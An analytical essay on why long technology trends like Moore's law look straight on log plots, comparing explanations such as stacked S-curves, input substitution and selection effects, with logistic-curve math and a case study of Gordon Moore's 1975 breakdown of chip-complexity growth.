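# Stacked S-curves and input substitution as an explanation of straight aggregate trend lines

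## Straight trend lines, S-curves and the competing explanations

Some measures of technology grow by about the same percentage every year for decades. The best known is the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to about two years, and chip makers kept roughly to that pace for decades. This pattern is called Moore's law. Economists have found long, regular declines in the cost of computing, and AI researchers have found regular growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

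Each of these measures is an aggregate trend, produced by several sources of growth, or drivers, together. For example, more components fit on a chip because engineers draw finer lines, make larger chips and waste less space between the parts. Individual drivers rarely grow steadily. They start slowly, speed up and then level off. The puzzle is why the total grows steadily when its drivers do not, and anyone who extends the trend line into the future is relying on some answer to it.

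### Log plots, doubling times and S-curves

On a log plot, equal vertical distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A quantity therefore traces a straight line if and only if it grows by a constant percentage each year, which means its doubling time is also constant. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For growth of 55 percent a year, the factor is 1.55 and the doubling time is 0.301 divided by 0.190, or about 1.6 years.

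An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. Saturation is the stage near the ceiling, where a driver adds little more. The table compares two invented quantities that both start at 1 and at first double about every two years. One keeps doubling, while the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 32.

| Year | Steady doubling | Its height on a log plot, in doublings | S-curve with a ceiling of 32 | Its height on a log plot, in doublings |
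|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 10.9 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 64 | 6 | 21.6 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 256 | 8 | 28.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10 | 31.1 | 5.0 |

Between years 16 and 20 the steady quantity quadruples, while the S-curve gains 9 percent. At year 4, though, their values are 4 and 3.7, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide, so early data cannot show whether a technology has a ceiling nearby. On a log plot, the S-curve's slow start disappears, because growth from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as any other doubling. The curve looks like a nearly straight line that gradually flattens.

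### One technology after another

The succession account holds that an aggregate trend stays straight because a new technology rises as the old one saturates. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars bought, after inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He sorted them into five generations, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 United States census, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers and machines built on integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. Each paradigm, he argues, follows an S-curve, and when it nears its limit a different approach takes over. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors, a different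 kind of device, replaced them. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limit too, with Moore's law ending by 2019 at the latest and circuits stacked in three dimensions becoming the sixth paradigm.

Kurzweil gives two reasons why this should continue. Better computers help engineers design the next computers, and people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. In his model of these effects, computing power per dollar is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that stock grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Those two assumptions alone produce growth at a constant percentage rate. When he adds exponentially growing spending, the percentage rate rises over time. Oddly, the model doesn't include technologies reaching their limits or being replaced by new ones. Growth in the equations comes only from feedback and spending, and the five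 paradigms appear only in the accompanying text.

His own chart curves upward even on a log scale. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. A longer and less selective record, which the economist William Nordhaus compiled from price and performance figures for 253 devices, also bends, but differently. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) divided the devices into seven stages, from manual arithmetic to the microprocessor, and found one major break in the trend, around the Second World War. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), put the gain in the century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten, and the average growth from 1940 to 2001 at 55 percent a year.

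These figures are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives a ten-thousandfold gain. Nordhaus's figures give a gain of only about 800-fold by 1950, even if his whole prewar factor of ten came after 1910 and the fast growth began in 1940. Kurzweil and Nordhaus measured somewhat different things, and Nordhaus's prewar figure is rough, but the discrepancy matters because mechanical and electromechanical calculators had replaced pencil and paper well before 1940, yet progress was still slow. A succession of technologies may be necessary for a long trend, but it does not determine how fast the trend rises.

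Nor did the acceleration continue. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 and looked at newer ways of buying computation, such as graphics processors and rented cloud machines. The cost of computing went on falling fast as the type of chip changed, which fits the succession account. But the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s, when Kurzweil's model would have it speeding up. (Their regression for conventional processors allowed a change of pace only in 2005 and in 2015, years they picked beforehand, so the date of the slowdown is approximate.)

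In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how Kurzweil extended his cascade of S-curves beyond computers, back to the Big Bang and forward to the merger of human and machine intelligence. They argue that much of the disagreement about whether AI will transform society comes from such assumptions about the long-run path of technology, not from the technical facts. The narrower claim that successive S-curves can add up to a straight trend line is more useful for explaining a given trend, and it predates Kurzweil's essay.

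### Foster, Christensen and the role of effort

Richard Foster, a management consultant at McKinsey, made the S-curve a standard tool of business strategy in his 1986 book *Innovation*. He advised companies to watch for their own curve to flatten and be ready to jump to the next one, which typically starts lower and ends higher. His curve plots performance against effort, not time. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on it gives the example of phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical that manufacturers made from naphthalene. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at several companies spent about 100 person-years trying to improve the process, and performance rose steadily. Between 1958 and 1972 they spent another 70 person-years and achieved little, and eventually progress stopped. Effort stayed at about five person-years a year throughout, so a loss of interest cannot explain the slowdown. The process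 had little room left for improvement, and ortho-xylene later displaced naphthalene as the main raw material.

Progress that follows an S-curve when plotted against effort may not follow one when plotted against time. If a company doubles its research staff while returns are falling, progress per year can hold steady for a while, and a plot against time won't show the saturation.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School also drew linked S-curves, but doubted how far they could guide a company. In a 1992 paper on hard disk components, he found that the same component seemed to level off at different points for different firms. The older component stopped improving at firms that moved their engineers to a newer one early, while rivals that kept working on it continued to make gains. He concluded that a technology can stop improving because people forecast that it is mature. This makes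 the historical record harder to interpret. In the succession account, the old technology levels off before the new one takes over, but a chart would look much the same if people had left the old technology while it still had room to improve.

### The rival explanations and what each would look like

Almost any long history of a technology includes new methods replacing old ones, so the stacked S-curve explanation has to be specific to be testable. If it is right about a trend, we should be able to name the drivers, measure what each contributed, show that each leveled off, and find a successor that contributed enough, soon enough, to fill the gap. The trend line should bend wherever no successor was ready. Stacked S-curves do not explain why successors should arrive on time.

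Input substitution offers a reason why one driver succeeds another. People direct money and effort to whatever brings the best return, so they shift to another driver as the returns on the current one fall. This is more a mechanism for succession than an alternative to it, and it should have observable effects of its own. Budgets and engineers should start to move before the old driver has quite stopped contributing. Some successors should have existed for years, neglected because the older method was still cheap to improve. The drivers' contributions should offset one another, so that the total is steadier than any of its parts. However, moving a fixed budget around secures the best return available but does not keep that return constant. If good options grow scarce, spending has to grow to keep the trend line straight.

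A trend line may also be straight because an industry treats it as a target. Kurzweil cites and rejects the view of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is "a set of industry expectations and goals". If every chip maker, equipment supplier and computer company plans for a doubling by a certain date, a firm that falls behind loses sales, and a firm that runs ahead gains little because its suppliers and customers are not ready. If this explanation is right, there should be published targets, extra spending whenever progress slips, and progress that seldom overshoots the target by much. Changes in the target should also come before changes in the pace. This cannot fully explain the trend in computing as a whole, because on Nordhaus's figures the fast growth began a quarter of a century before Moore published a forecast.

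Another possibility is that the trend comes from steady growth in one underlying input, such as money, researchers or computing power, rather than from many separate drivers. If output rises as a fixed power of that input, as economists usually assume, then constant percentage growth in the input gives constant percentage growth in the output. The trend should then follow the input closely, slow when the input slows, and change little when one technique replaces another. Some fields seem to depend heavily on one input. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examined computing power in chess, the board game Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in performance to it. At the lower end, about half of the progress came from something else. The explanation can also be incomplete, because computing power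 is itself an aggregate trend whose regular growth needs explaining.

The drivers may also add up to a straight line by coincidence. When a dozen independent drivers start and stop at scattered times, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total looks smoother than any one of them. Any smooth curve also looks straight over a short enough stretch. Kurzweil uses this point against people who expect progress to be linear, but it applies equally to a few years of points on a log plot. If a trend is coincidental, other drivers should not grow faster to compensate when one has a weak year. The line should also be least reliable where few drivers contribute or where the record covers only a few doublings.

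Finally, the straightness may be a selection effect, meaning that it appears because people picked or kept the cases that fit. Selection can affect which trends, data points and measures people use. A trend that wobbled for ten years and then ended is unlikely to be named a law. Kurzweil's 49 machines are famous ones, and machines that were fast for their time were probably more likely to become famous. He also uses speed per dollar instead of transistors per chip. That choice is reasonable because speed per dollar captures design improvements that a transistor count misses, but it also keeps the trend going after transistors stop shrinking.

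Coyle and Hampton's data show how much the choice of measure can matter. They used a standard set of tests that measures both how quickly a processor finishes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time (its throughput). Single-task scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, when chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chips and began to put several processor cores on each chip instead. Throughput scores, which benefit from the extra cores, kept improving at their earlier pace until around 2015. In 2014, someone looking for an unbroken trend would have found one in the throughput scores but not in the single-task scores. If selection explains the famous trends, a large sample of technologies, chosen without regard to the shape of their curves, should contain many whose trends bent or stalled, and trends should tend to do worse after they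 become famous than before.

Several of these explanations can hold in one case. An industry with a published target still needs substitutes to meet it, and a steadily growing budget may pay for the search for them. Their predictions differ most clearly when a driver fails sooner than anyone expected. If people are substituting or aiming at a target, they should move their effort elsewhere, and the line should recover after a dip. If independent drivers happened to add up to a straight line, nothing should make up for the loss, and the line should bend and not recover. If one input underlies the trend, the failure should hardly matter as long as that input keeps growing.

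## When successive S-curves add up to a straight line

S-curves can add up to almost any rising shape, including a line that bends, a line that stalls and a staircase. Writers on technology still often treat the sum as an explanation in itself. For example, *The real cost of sequencing* (2016), a paper on the cost of reading DNA, describes Moore's law and similar trends in chip factories and hard disks as "the superposition of multiple S-curve trajectories". Only some combinations of S-curves give a straight line on a log plot, and a little algebra shows which.

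### One S-curve on a log plot

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the measure at time t, L is its ceiling, k is its early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half its ceiling. As Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, the curve results from y growing at the percentage rate k(1 − y/L) at every moment. This rate is the slope of the curve on a log plot. While y is far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1, so the slope is close to k and the curve climbs like an exponential. The slope falls to k/2 at the midpoint and then towards zero.

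The S-curve in the earlier table, which starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 32, has a k of about 0.35 a year. Its doubling time is two years at the start and four years at the midpoint, shortly before year 10. By year 16, when it reaches 90 percent of the ceiling, doubling at its current growth rate would take 20 years. On a log plot, the curve rises in a nearly straight line and then flattens quite sharply. At the midpoint it is only one doubling below its ceiling, a gap that is hard to see on a chart covering a thousandfold range. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measure the length of the rise as the time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, which is ln 81 divided by k, or about 4.4/k.

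Even perfectly measured early data can reveal little about an S-curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow at an exactly constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Before the slowdown, curves with quite different ceilings coincide. Forecasters who fit a logistic curve to early data tend to find that the slowdown is just beginning. In a simulated epidemic, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Oil forecasters have made a similar mistake for decades, repeatedly predicting an imminent peak in world production while production kept rising. So a straight aggregate trend gives little warning that its newest driver is about to level off, and an S-curve fitted to that trend is poor evidence that the driver is about to do so.

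The trend produced by successive S-curves depends on their ceilings. Suppose that four technologies, each with a ceiling of 32, arrive in turn and that their contributions add. The total levels off at 32, then 64, then 96, then 128. The second technology doubles the total, but the third adds only 0.58 of a doubling and the fourth 0.42, so the line on a log plot bends downward even though each technology contributes the same amount. To keep the line straight, each ceiling has to be a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 32, then 1,024, then 32,768.

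A sum of logistic curves does not have to form a straight line. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a sum to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since the 1950s, giving each wave its own ceiling, midpoint and speed. It forecast that the deep learning wave would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation followed. The formula contains only waves that had already begun, so this result was almost inevitable. The forecast also concerns how many notable systems people build, not how capable those systems are.

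### A staircase of equal steps

If each new technology multiplies performance by the same factor, each adds a step of the same height on a log plot. Suppose the steps themselves are logistic:

log P(t) = the sum over n of h / (1 + e^(−(t − nD)/w))

P is performance, h is the height of each step, D is the number of years between successive midpoints, and w sets the width of each step. A step takes 4.4w years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its height. Once the sequence is under way, the line rises by h every D years, so its average slope is h/D for any w. The value of w determines how evenly the rise is spread over time.

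For example, if each technology multiplies performance by 16, which is four doublings, and a new one arrives every eight years, performance doubles every two years on average. The table compares wide steps, which take slightly longer than eight years to rise, with narrow steps, which are nearly finished before the next begins.

| | Wide steps (w = 0.25 D) | Narrow steps (w = 0.1 D) |
|---|---|---|
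| Time for a step to go from 10 to 90 percent | 8.8 years (1.1 D) | 3.5 years (0.44 D) |
| Slope as a share of its average | 86 to 114 percent | 13 to 250 percent |
| Doubling time | 1.75 to 2.3 years | 0.8 to 15 years |
| Greatest distance from a perfectly straight line | a factor of 1.06 | a factor of 1.65 |

When the steps are wide, each technology speeds up as its predecessor slows down, and the two changes nearly cancel. Narrow steps leave a lull between technologies, when performance hardly improves, but they can still look fairly straight on a long chart. Forty years of this growth is 20 doublings, a millionfold gain, and the staircase is never more than about 0.7 of a doubling from the line, which is less than 4 percent of the chart's height. Someone who relies on such a chart to plan for steady progress over the next two years could therefore be badly wrong.

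The example also assumes that every step arrives on time. If one technology in the wide-step case arrives four years late, the doubling time rises to about 5.4 years during the gap. After growth resumes, performance stays at a quarter of the level on its original trend unless later technologies arrive early or bring larger gains.

Shrinking gains bend the trend line more than late arrivals do. If each technology brings only four-fifths as many doublings as the last, the gains are 4, then 3.2, then 2.56, and they never add up to more than 20 however many technologies follow. The line could stay straight only if the intervals between technologies shrank at the same rate, from 8 years to 6.4 to 5.1, and to less than a year by the eleventh. This is impossible to keep up, since an endless series of technologies would have to fit into 40 years.

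Burg and Ausubel found that transistor density, measured per square millimeter, appears to have risen in distinct steps. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor and then from Intel, and fitted six logistic waves to the logarithm of density. The waves' midpoints fall in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. Each wave after the first raised the density ceiling by a factor of roughly 8 to 22. The rise typically took about six years, and at least three years of negligible growth followed.

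If each wave is a logistic step, these figures imply a doubling time of about one year at the height of the 1999 wave and about ten years in the mid-1980s. The average doubling time is a little over two years. The steps and the intervals between them varied, but they were similar enough that the record looks like one or two straight lines on a log plot.

The plateaus may not have been quite so flat. To get starting values for the fit, Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm that searched for a rise followed by at least four level years and gave preference to steady stretches, so it favored a staircase. The data also come from one company at a time, and Intel could pause between product generations while the industry's best density kept improving elsewhere. The number of steps also depends on how much detail the fit includes. A version with only two waves, centered on 1979 and 2008, also beat the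 plain exponential on a standard statistical score that penalizes extra parameters, though six waves beat both.

### A fixed stock of drivers multiplied together

In a staircase, something new keeps arriving. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyze what happens when nothing does. These three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue that AI progress may be a product of a few technologies, each of which follows an S-curve, and they fitted a version with two drivers to the lengths of task that AI models can complete. Their Theorem 3.1 covers a simplified case with k drivers (k here is a count, no longer a growth rate):

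f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling and an early growth rate of 1. The drivers' midpoints are α apart, where α is at least 2.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so its slope on a log plot is the sum of the drivers' slopes. Each driver climbs with a slope of 1 and then levels off to a slope of 0. The total slope is therefore the number of drivers that haven't yet saturated, with the changes smoothed out around each midpoint. The slope starts at k, when all k drivers are climbing, and drops by 1 as each one saturates, until it reaches zero.

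If five drivers would each double the total every five years on their own, together they double it every year while all five are growing. When the first saturates, the doubling time rises to 1.25 years, then to 1.7, 2.5 and 5 years as the next three saturate. Growth stops when the fifth saturates.

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds that fit this picture. Up to x = 0, f stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential, e^(kx) times a constant. Beyond the last midpoint it lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In the long middle phase Ge and colleagues approximate it as

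f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

The logarithm of this expression is a parabola whose slope, k − x/α, declines steadily from k to zero. So the line flattens while the drivers saturate one after another. It is straight only before the first midpoint, when all the drivers are growing at once rather than in succession.

The formula gives a slowdown that starts early and continues to the end. This does not fit well with the paper's description of progress that "continues exponentially until the final inflection point". The paper's next sentence says that the base of the exponent becomes smaller along the way, but a shrinking base means a lengthening doubling time, which is not exponential growth in the ordinary sense. A reader who took only the first sentence from the theorem would expect a straight line and then an abrupt end.

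The theorem's practical relevance depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the simplified product, an immature driver has a value close to zero and multiplies the rest by that value. Every driver, including those that mature last, also grows at full speed from the start. Real technologies seldom behave this way. An immature technology usually doesn't affect the rest, so it should multiply the total by about 1.

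Ge and colleagues use such a form when they turn to data, multiplying the base model's ability by 1 plus a term for reasoning. As the reasoning term rises from almost nothing to its ceiling, the total rises by a fixed factor and then levels off, which appears as a step on a log scale. A series of such drivers, evenly spaced and equally strong, would produce the staircase again, and the line would stay roughly straight until the last one saturated. A fixed stock of drivers runs out however one writes the product, but the form of the product determines whether the line bends early or stays roughly straight until then.

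It is also uncertain whether the drivers multiply. Ge and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and say that validating it needs substantial work. In its favor, they point out that reasoning can't exist without a strong base model and greatly improves one. In many other technologies the parts add rather than multiply, as the costs of a machine's components do, and this has quite different consequences.

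### Many components or a few

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a well-known model of how such additive costs fall. A technology consists of n components, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. It improves by trial and error. In each attempt, a randomly chosen component and the others affected by changing it, d components in total, get new costs drawn at random. The new version is kept only if the combined cost of those d components is lower than before.

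In the simplest case, a single component's cost starts between 0 and 1, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost from that range, with all values equally likely. A draw beats the current cost c with probability c, and when it does, it halves the cost on average. The average percentage gain from a success therefore stays the same, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. The expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t).

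With more components and more interaction, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts. The exponent is 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and d is the number of components each change disturbs. If γd is 3, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 percent, which is typical of real industries. Progress is slower when each change disturbs more components, but the long-run rate does not depend on the total number of components.

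Progress in this model can be steady even though no component follows an S-curve with a hard ceiling and no new technology ever replaces the old one. How steady it is depends on the bottlenecks, the components that improve most slowly and so come to make up most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs, 50,000 times each. In one design, four components were equally slow. Their separate jumps averaged out, and total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, a single component was much slower than the rest. Total cost stayed level for long periods, then dropped sharply whenever a rare attempt to improve that component succeeded. Improvement is therefore steadier when costs are spread over many comparable components than when they are concentrated in a few. The coincidence explanation relies on the same averaging.

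In the model, cost falls along a straight line when both cost and the cumulative number of attempts are on logarithmic scales. For cost to fall by a constant percentage a year, cumulative attempts also have to grow by a constant percentage a year. If engineers instead make the same number of attempts each year, the total takes longer and longer to double, and the yearly percentage drop in cost shrinks. With γd at 3 and cumulative attempts doubling every two years, cost halves every six years. McNerney and colleagues can therefore account for the smoothness of a trend, but the trend's straightness over time has to come from steadily growing effort.

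Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested part of this on 27 kinds of technology whose performance improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. They estimated how strongly each technology's components interact by counting six words in its patents that tend to signal interaction problems. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which is fairly high for such an indirect measure. This supports the model's prediction about how fast technologies improve, but the study did not test how steadily they improve. The model also assumes that engineers try changes at random, regardless of what they already know, a simplification that McNerney and colleagues acknowledge.

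### Where new steps come from

Basnet and Magee had earlier modeled the supply of new ideas in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). In their simulations, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones. Each idea gets, on average, one chance per time step to combine with another, and the attempt succeeds with probability 0.25. If inventors can reuse ideas without limit, the pool grows by about 12 percent per step indefinitely, which appears as a straight line on a log plot.

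Basnet and Magee thought unlimited reuse unrealistic because an invention that uses the same basic principle twice is hardly new, so they allowed each combination to use a basic idea only once. A pool that starts with n basic ideas can then have at most 2ⁿ − 1 members, which is 31 for five basic ideas, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The pool grows exponentially for a while, then slows and stops, like a single S-curve.

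To restart growth, they let new basic ideas arrive from science, one each time scientific understanding has grown by a certain factor since the last. They ran nine versions, starting with 5, 10 or 20 basic ideas and requiring understanding to grow by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 5. Seven of them grew at close to the theoretical rate of 0.118 per step. The two that started with five ideas and received new ones slowly grew at only 0.055 and 0.039, in a series of bumps and stalls. This is because each new basic idea doubles the number of possible combinations, so once a pool has reached its ceiling, its average growth rate is one doubling divided by the waiting time between new ideas.

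One of the seven successful versions also had a slow supply of new ideas. Its trend line stayed straight because it started with 20 basic ideas and never came near its ceiling during the run. Another version, with ten ideas and the same slow supply, grew smoothly for a long time before it began to stall, although its average rate over the whole run was a normal 0.117. The early part of these two runs would not have shown that one would run short, or that neither was receiving new ideas fast enough to last.

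The steady arrivals in these simulations come from the model's assumptions. Scientific understanding grows roughly exponentially in the model, so it passes each threshold at fairly regular intervals. The staircase and the other constructions also get their steady arrivals from their assumptions. For a line to be straight, new drivers have to arrive at a regular rate, multiply performance by about the same factor each time, and overlap enough to cover one another's slow periods. If one of these conditions weakens, another has to improve to compensate. Logistic curves don't produce these conditions, and a straight line on a chart can't show which of them held or how much longer they will.

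## Chip complexity from 1959 to 1975: Moore's own breakdown

In 1975, while his trend line for chip complexity still looked straight, Gordon Moore broke the growth into its drivers and used the result to forecast a slowdown. Twenty years later he compared the forecast with what had happened. Few long trends have been tested this way, and the comparison is direct evidence on whether a trend line bends when it loses a driver.

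### Five chips and a cost curve

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost over more of them, making each one cheaper. But past a certain size, flaws ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip in 1965, and that number had roughly doubled every year. Moore extended that trend for ten years to forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

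Moore's line rested on five points. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, used a handwritten note by Moore and a 1967 photograph to work out which chips he had probably plotted. All came from Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore directed research. Their component counts were 1 in 1959 (a single transistor), 7 in 1962, 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965, and EEJournal lists the same counts in *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. That is 5.9 doublings in six years.

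Moore could have drawn a less regular line from the same company's products. The photograph shows a different chip for 1963, with 33 components instead of 18. With that chip on the plot, complexity would have jumped in 1963 and hardly moved in 1964. Moore may have chosen the smaller chip because he was looking for the lowest cost per component.

Other engineers made forecasts at about the same time as Moore. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts that Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted in 1964 that a single wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates by 1974. Moore was in the audience and thought this ridiculous. Burg and Ausubel mention a 1964 forecast from Texas Instruments that turned out to be far too low. Moore's forecast probably became famous partly because it was the accurate one, but that doesn't explain why chips kept improving so regularly.

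### Sixteen doublings from three drivers

By 1975 the most complex chips still lay close to the trend line. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) examines where the gains had come from. Doubling every year for 16 years multiplies complexity by about 65,000. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area because fewer defects let manufacturers make bigger working chips. Lines on the chips had narrowed from about 25 micrometers in the first integrated circuits to 5 micrometers in the 1975 chip. The area a component needs shrinks with the square of the line width and spacing, and Moore estimated that finer lines had raised density 32-fold.

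Larger chips and finer lines together account for a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". The three factors multiply, so the total number of doublings is the sum of the doublings from each.

| Driver | Gain, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Years per doubling on its own | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.7 | Steady for the next several years |
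| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 | Steady, with no basic obstacle before about one micrometer |
| Cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.7 | 2.4 | At most another factor of four |
| All three | about 65,000-fold | 16 | 1.0 | Slowing to a doubling about every two years |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean wasting less of the chip's surface. Wiring and the structures that isolated components from one another took up much of the area of early chips. Engineers found more compact ways to isolate components, made the components smaller relative to the line width, and adopted metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) circuits, which pack more tightly.

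This kind of progress ends once components fill the chip and there is no waste left to remove. The record chip of 1975 had almost reached that point. It was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which stores data as small packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. The components in the array need no electrical contacts of their own, so the electrodes can sit as close together as the line width allows. Moore doubted that better packing could bring even another factor of four, so he set four as the limit for all future cleverness. At its earlier pace, cleverness would provide that factor of four, or two doublings, in a little under five years, so Moore expected the slower slope by the end of the decade.

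Larger chips and finer lines, the two remaining drivers, had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, but Moore wrote "every two years". In his 1995 speech *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he said that he had credited these two drivers with half of the progress, although their true share was "more like 60 percent", because he did not think the data were good enough for anything more precise. Halving the growth rate turns a doubling every year into one every two years. Over 20 years, the rounding makes about a threefold difference.

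Moore's breakdown resembles the fixed set of drivers that Ge and colleagues analyzed. The 1959–1975 line was straight mainly because three drivers grew at the same time, and it did not need a new driver to replace an exhausted one. Within cleverness, however, newer methods did replace older ones.

### The bend came early

The slope changed at once, without the five-year delay that Moore had forecast. He had expected CCD memories to keep complexity on the old line for a while, because Intel had a 64-kilobit version almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the chip's packaging could release enough charge in the silicon to destroy a stored bit. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and the new memories never reached the market.

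In a later talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore said, "My data said it ought to change right then," and explained that he had added the five years because of what he had seen in the laboratory. Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that such inside knowledge makes Moore's prediction of a slowdown less impressive. But here it made the forecast worse, because the arithmetic alone would have given Moore the right date.

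In the 1995 speech, Moore reported that the other two drivers had continued much as before. Line widths had kept shrinking almost exactly on their old trend for another 20 years, while chip area had grown slightly more slowly. The 1975 CCD chip had 32,000 components, and a 64-megabit memory chip, which Moore expected to go on sale in 1995 or 1996, has about 67 million transistors. That is 11 doublings in 20 or 21 years, or one every 1.8 to 1.9 years. This is between the 1.7 years that the two drivers imply and the two years that Moore had announced, and he judged it to be very close to what the two drivers imply.

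This counts against input substitution in this period. If people had responded to the loss of cleverness by working harder on chip area or line width, at least one of these should have started to improve faster after 1975, but neither did for about two decades. Moore later reported in *No Exponential is Forever* that new generations of finer lines were arriving every two years instead of every three. The early line also doesn't look like the result of an industry target, since Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around his 1975 forecast.

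The figure for cleverness is less secure than the other two because Moore did not measure it. He calculated it as whatever the other drivers left unexplained in the 65,000-fold gain that a doubling every year would have produced. The chip actually had 32,000 components, which makes the remainder about 50-fold. Any error in the estimates for area or line width also affects the remainder. But the forecast of the new slope depends only on the two drivers he measured.

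Cleverness may not have run out completely, either. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, the standard computer memory chips, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found that the number of transistors per square millimeter doubled about every 26 months. Finer lines alone would have doubled it about every 36 months, based on Moore's later statement that dimensions halved every six years. On these figures, a little over a quarter of the gain in density came from something other than finer lines, though the estimate is rough because the fitted curve explains only 76 percent of the variation. Mollick credits the progress of DRAM entirely to finer lines and larger chips, but larger chips do not increase density, so designers were probably still finding better ways to pack memory cells.

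Another explanation for the slower slope, given in the Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1965*, is the growing number of microprocessors in the data, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore did not make this argument in 1975. His latest data point was a memory chip, and he based the forecast on the limits of packing. A change in the mix of chips could still have affected later charts that combined the two types.

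### How straight the line was before 1975

Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Mollick found a 1979 article in which Moore explains that it was hard to find products from those years whose complexity came close to what was possible. Mollick concludes that the missing chips would have fallen below the line and made it look much less regular, though he could not find their exact component counts.

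The chips Laws identified in the 1967 photograph include one from 1966 with 125 components and one from 1967 with about 264, and both lie almost exactly on the line. But Moore had asked a colleague, Harry Sello, for slides that illustrated the trend, so these chips were not a neutral sample. The later chip was also unusual because its 32 logic gates could be wired together differently for each customer, and Laws estimated its component count from a photograph. The industry's best commercial chips may well have fallen behind the line in the late 1960s and then caught up. If so, growth before 1975 was less steady than it looks on the chart, although the average rate over the whole period would be about the same.

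People in the industry were slow to notice the bend. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, wrote that he had yet to see any significant departure from Moore's law. Mollick points out that Noyce's articles that year reused Moore's 1975 graphs without adding newer chips. After two years at the slower pace, complexity would have been less than a factor of two below the old line, a gap easy to miss among scattered points.

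### Waves in chip density

Moore treated each driver as a steady trend, while Burg and Ausubel looked for surges and pauses. They measured transistors per square millimeter, which excludes the effect of larger chips and leaves the gains from finer lines and cleverness.

Their first model used two successive exponential trends, with density doubling every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973. Moore's breakdown implies similar figures. Finer lines and cleverness together gave 11.7 doublings in 16 years, or one every 16 months, while finer lines alone would give one every 38 months. The agreement supports his account of the bend, although both analyses draw on Fairchild's early chips. The break comes soon after Intel's first microprocessors in 1971, so part of it could reflect the change from one kind of chip to another, much as the museum suggests for the trend in general.

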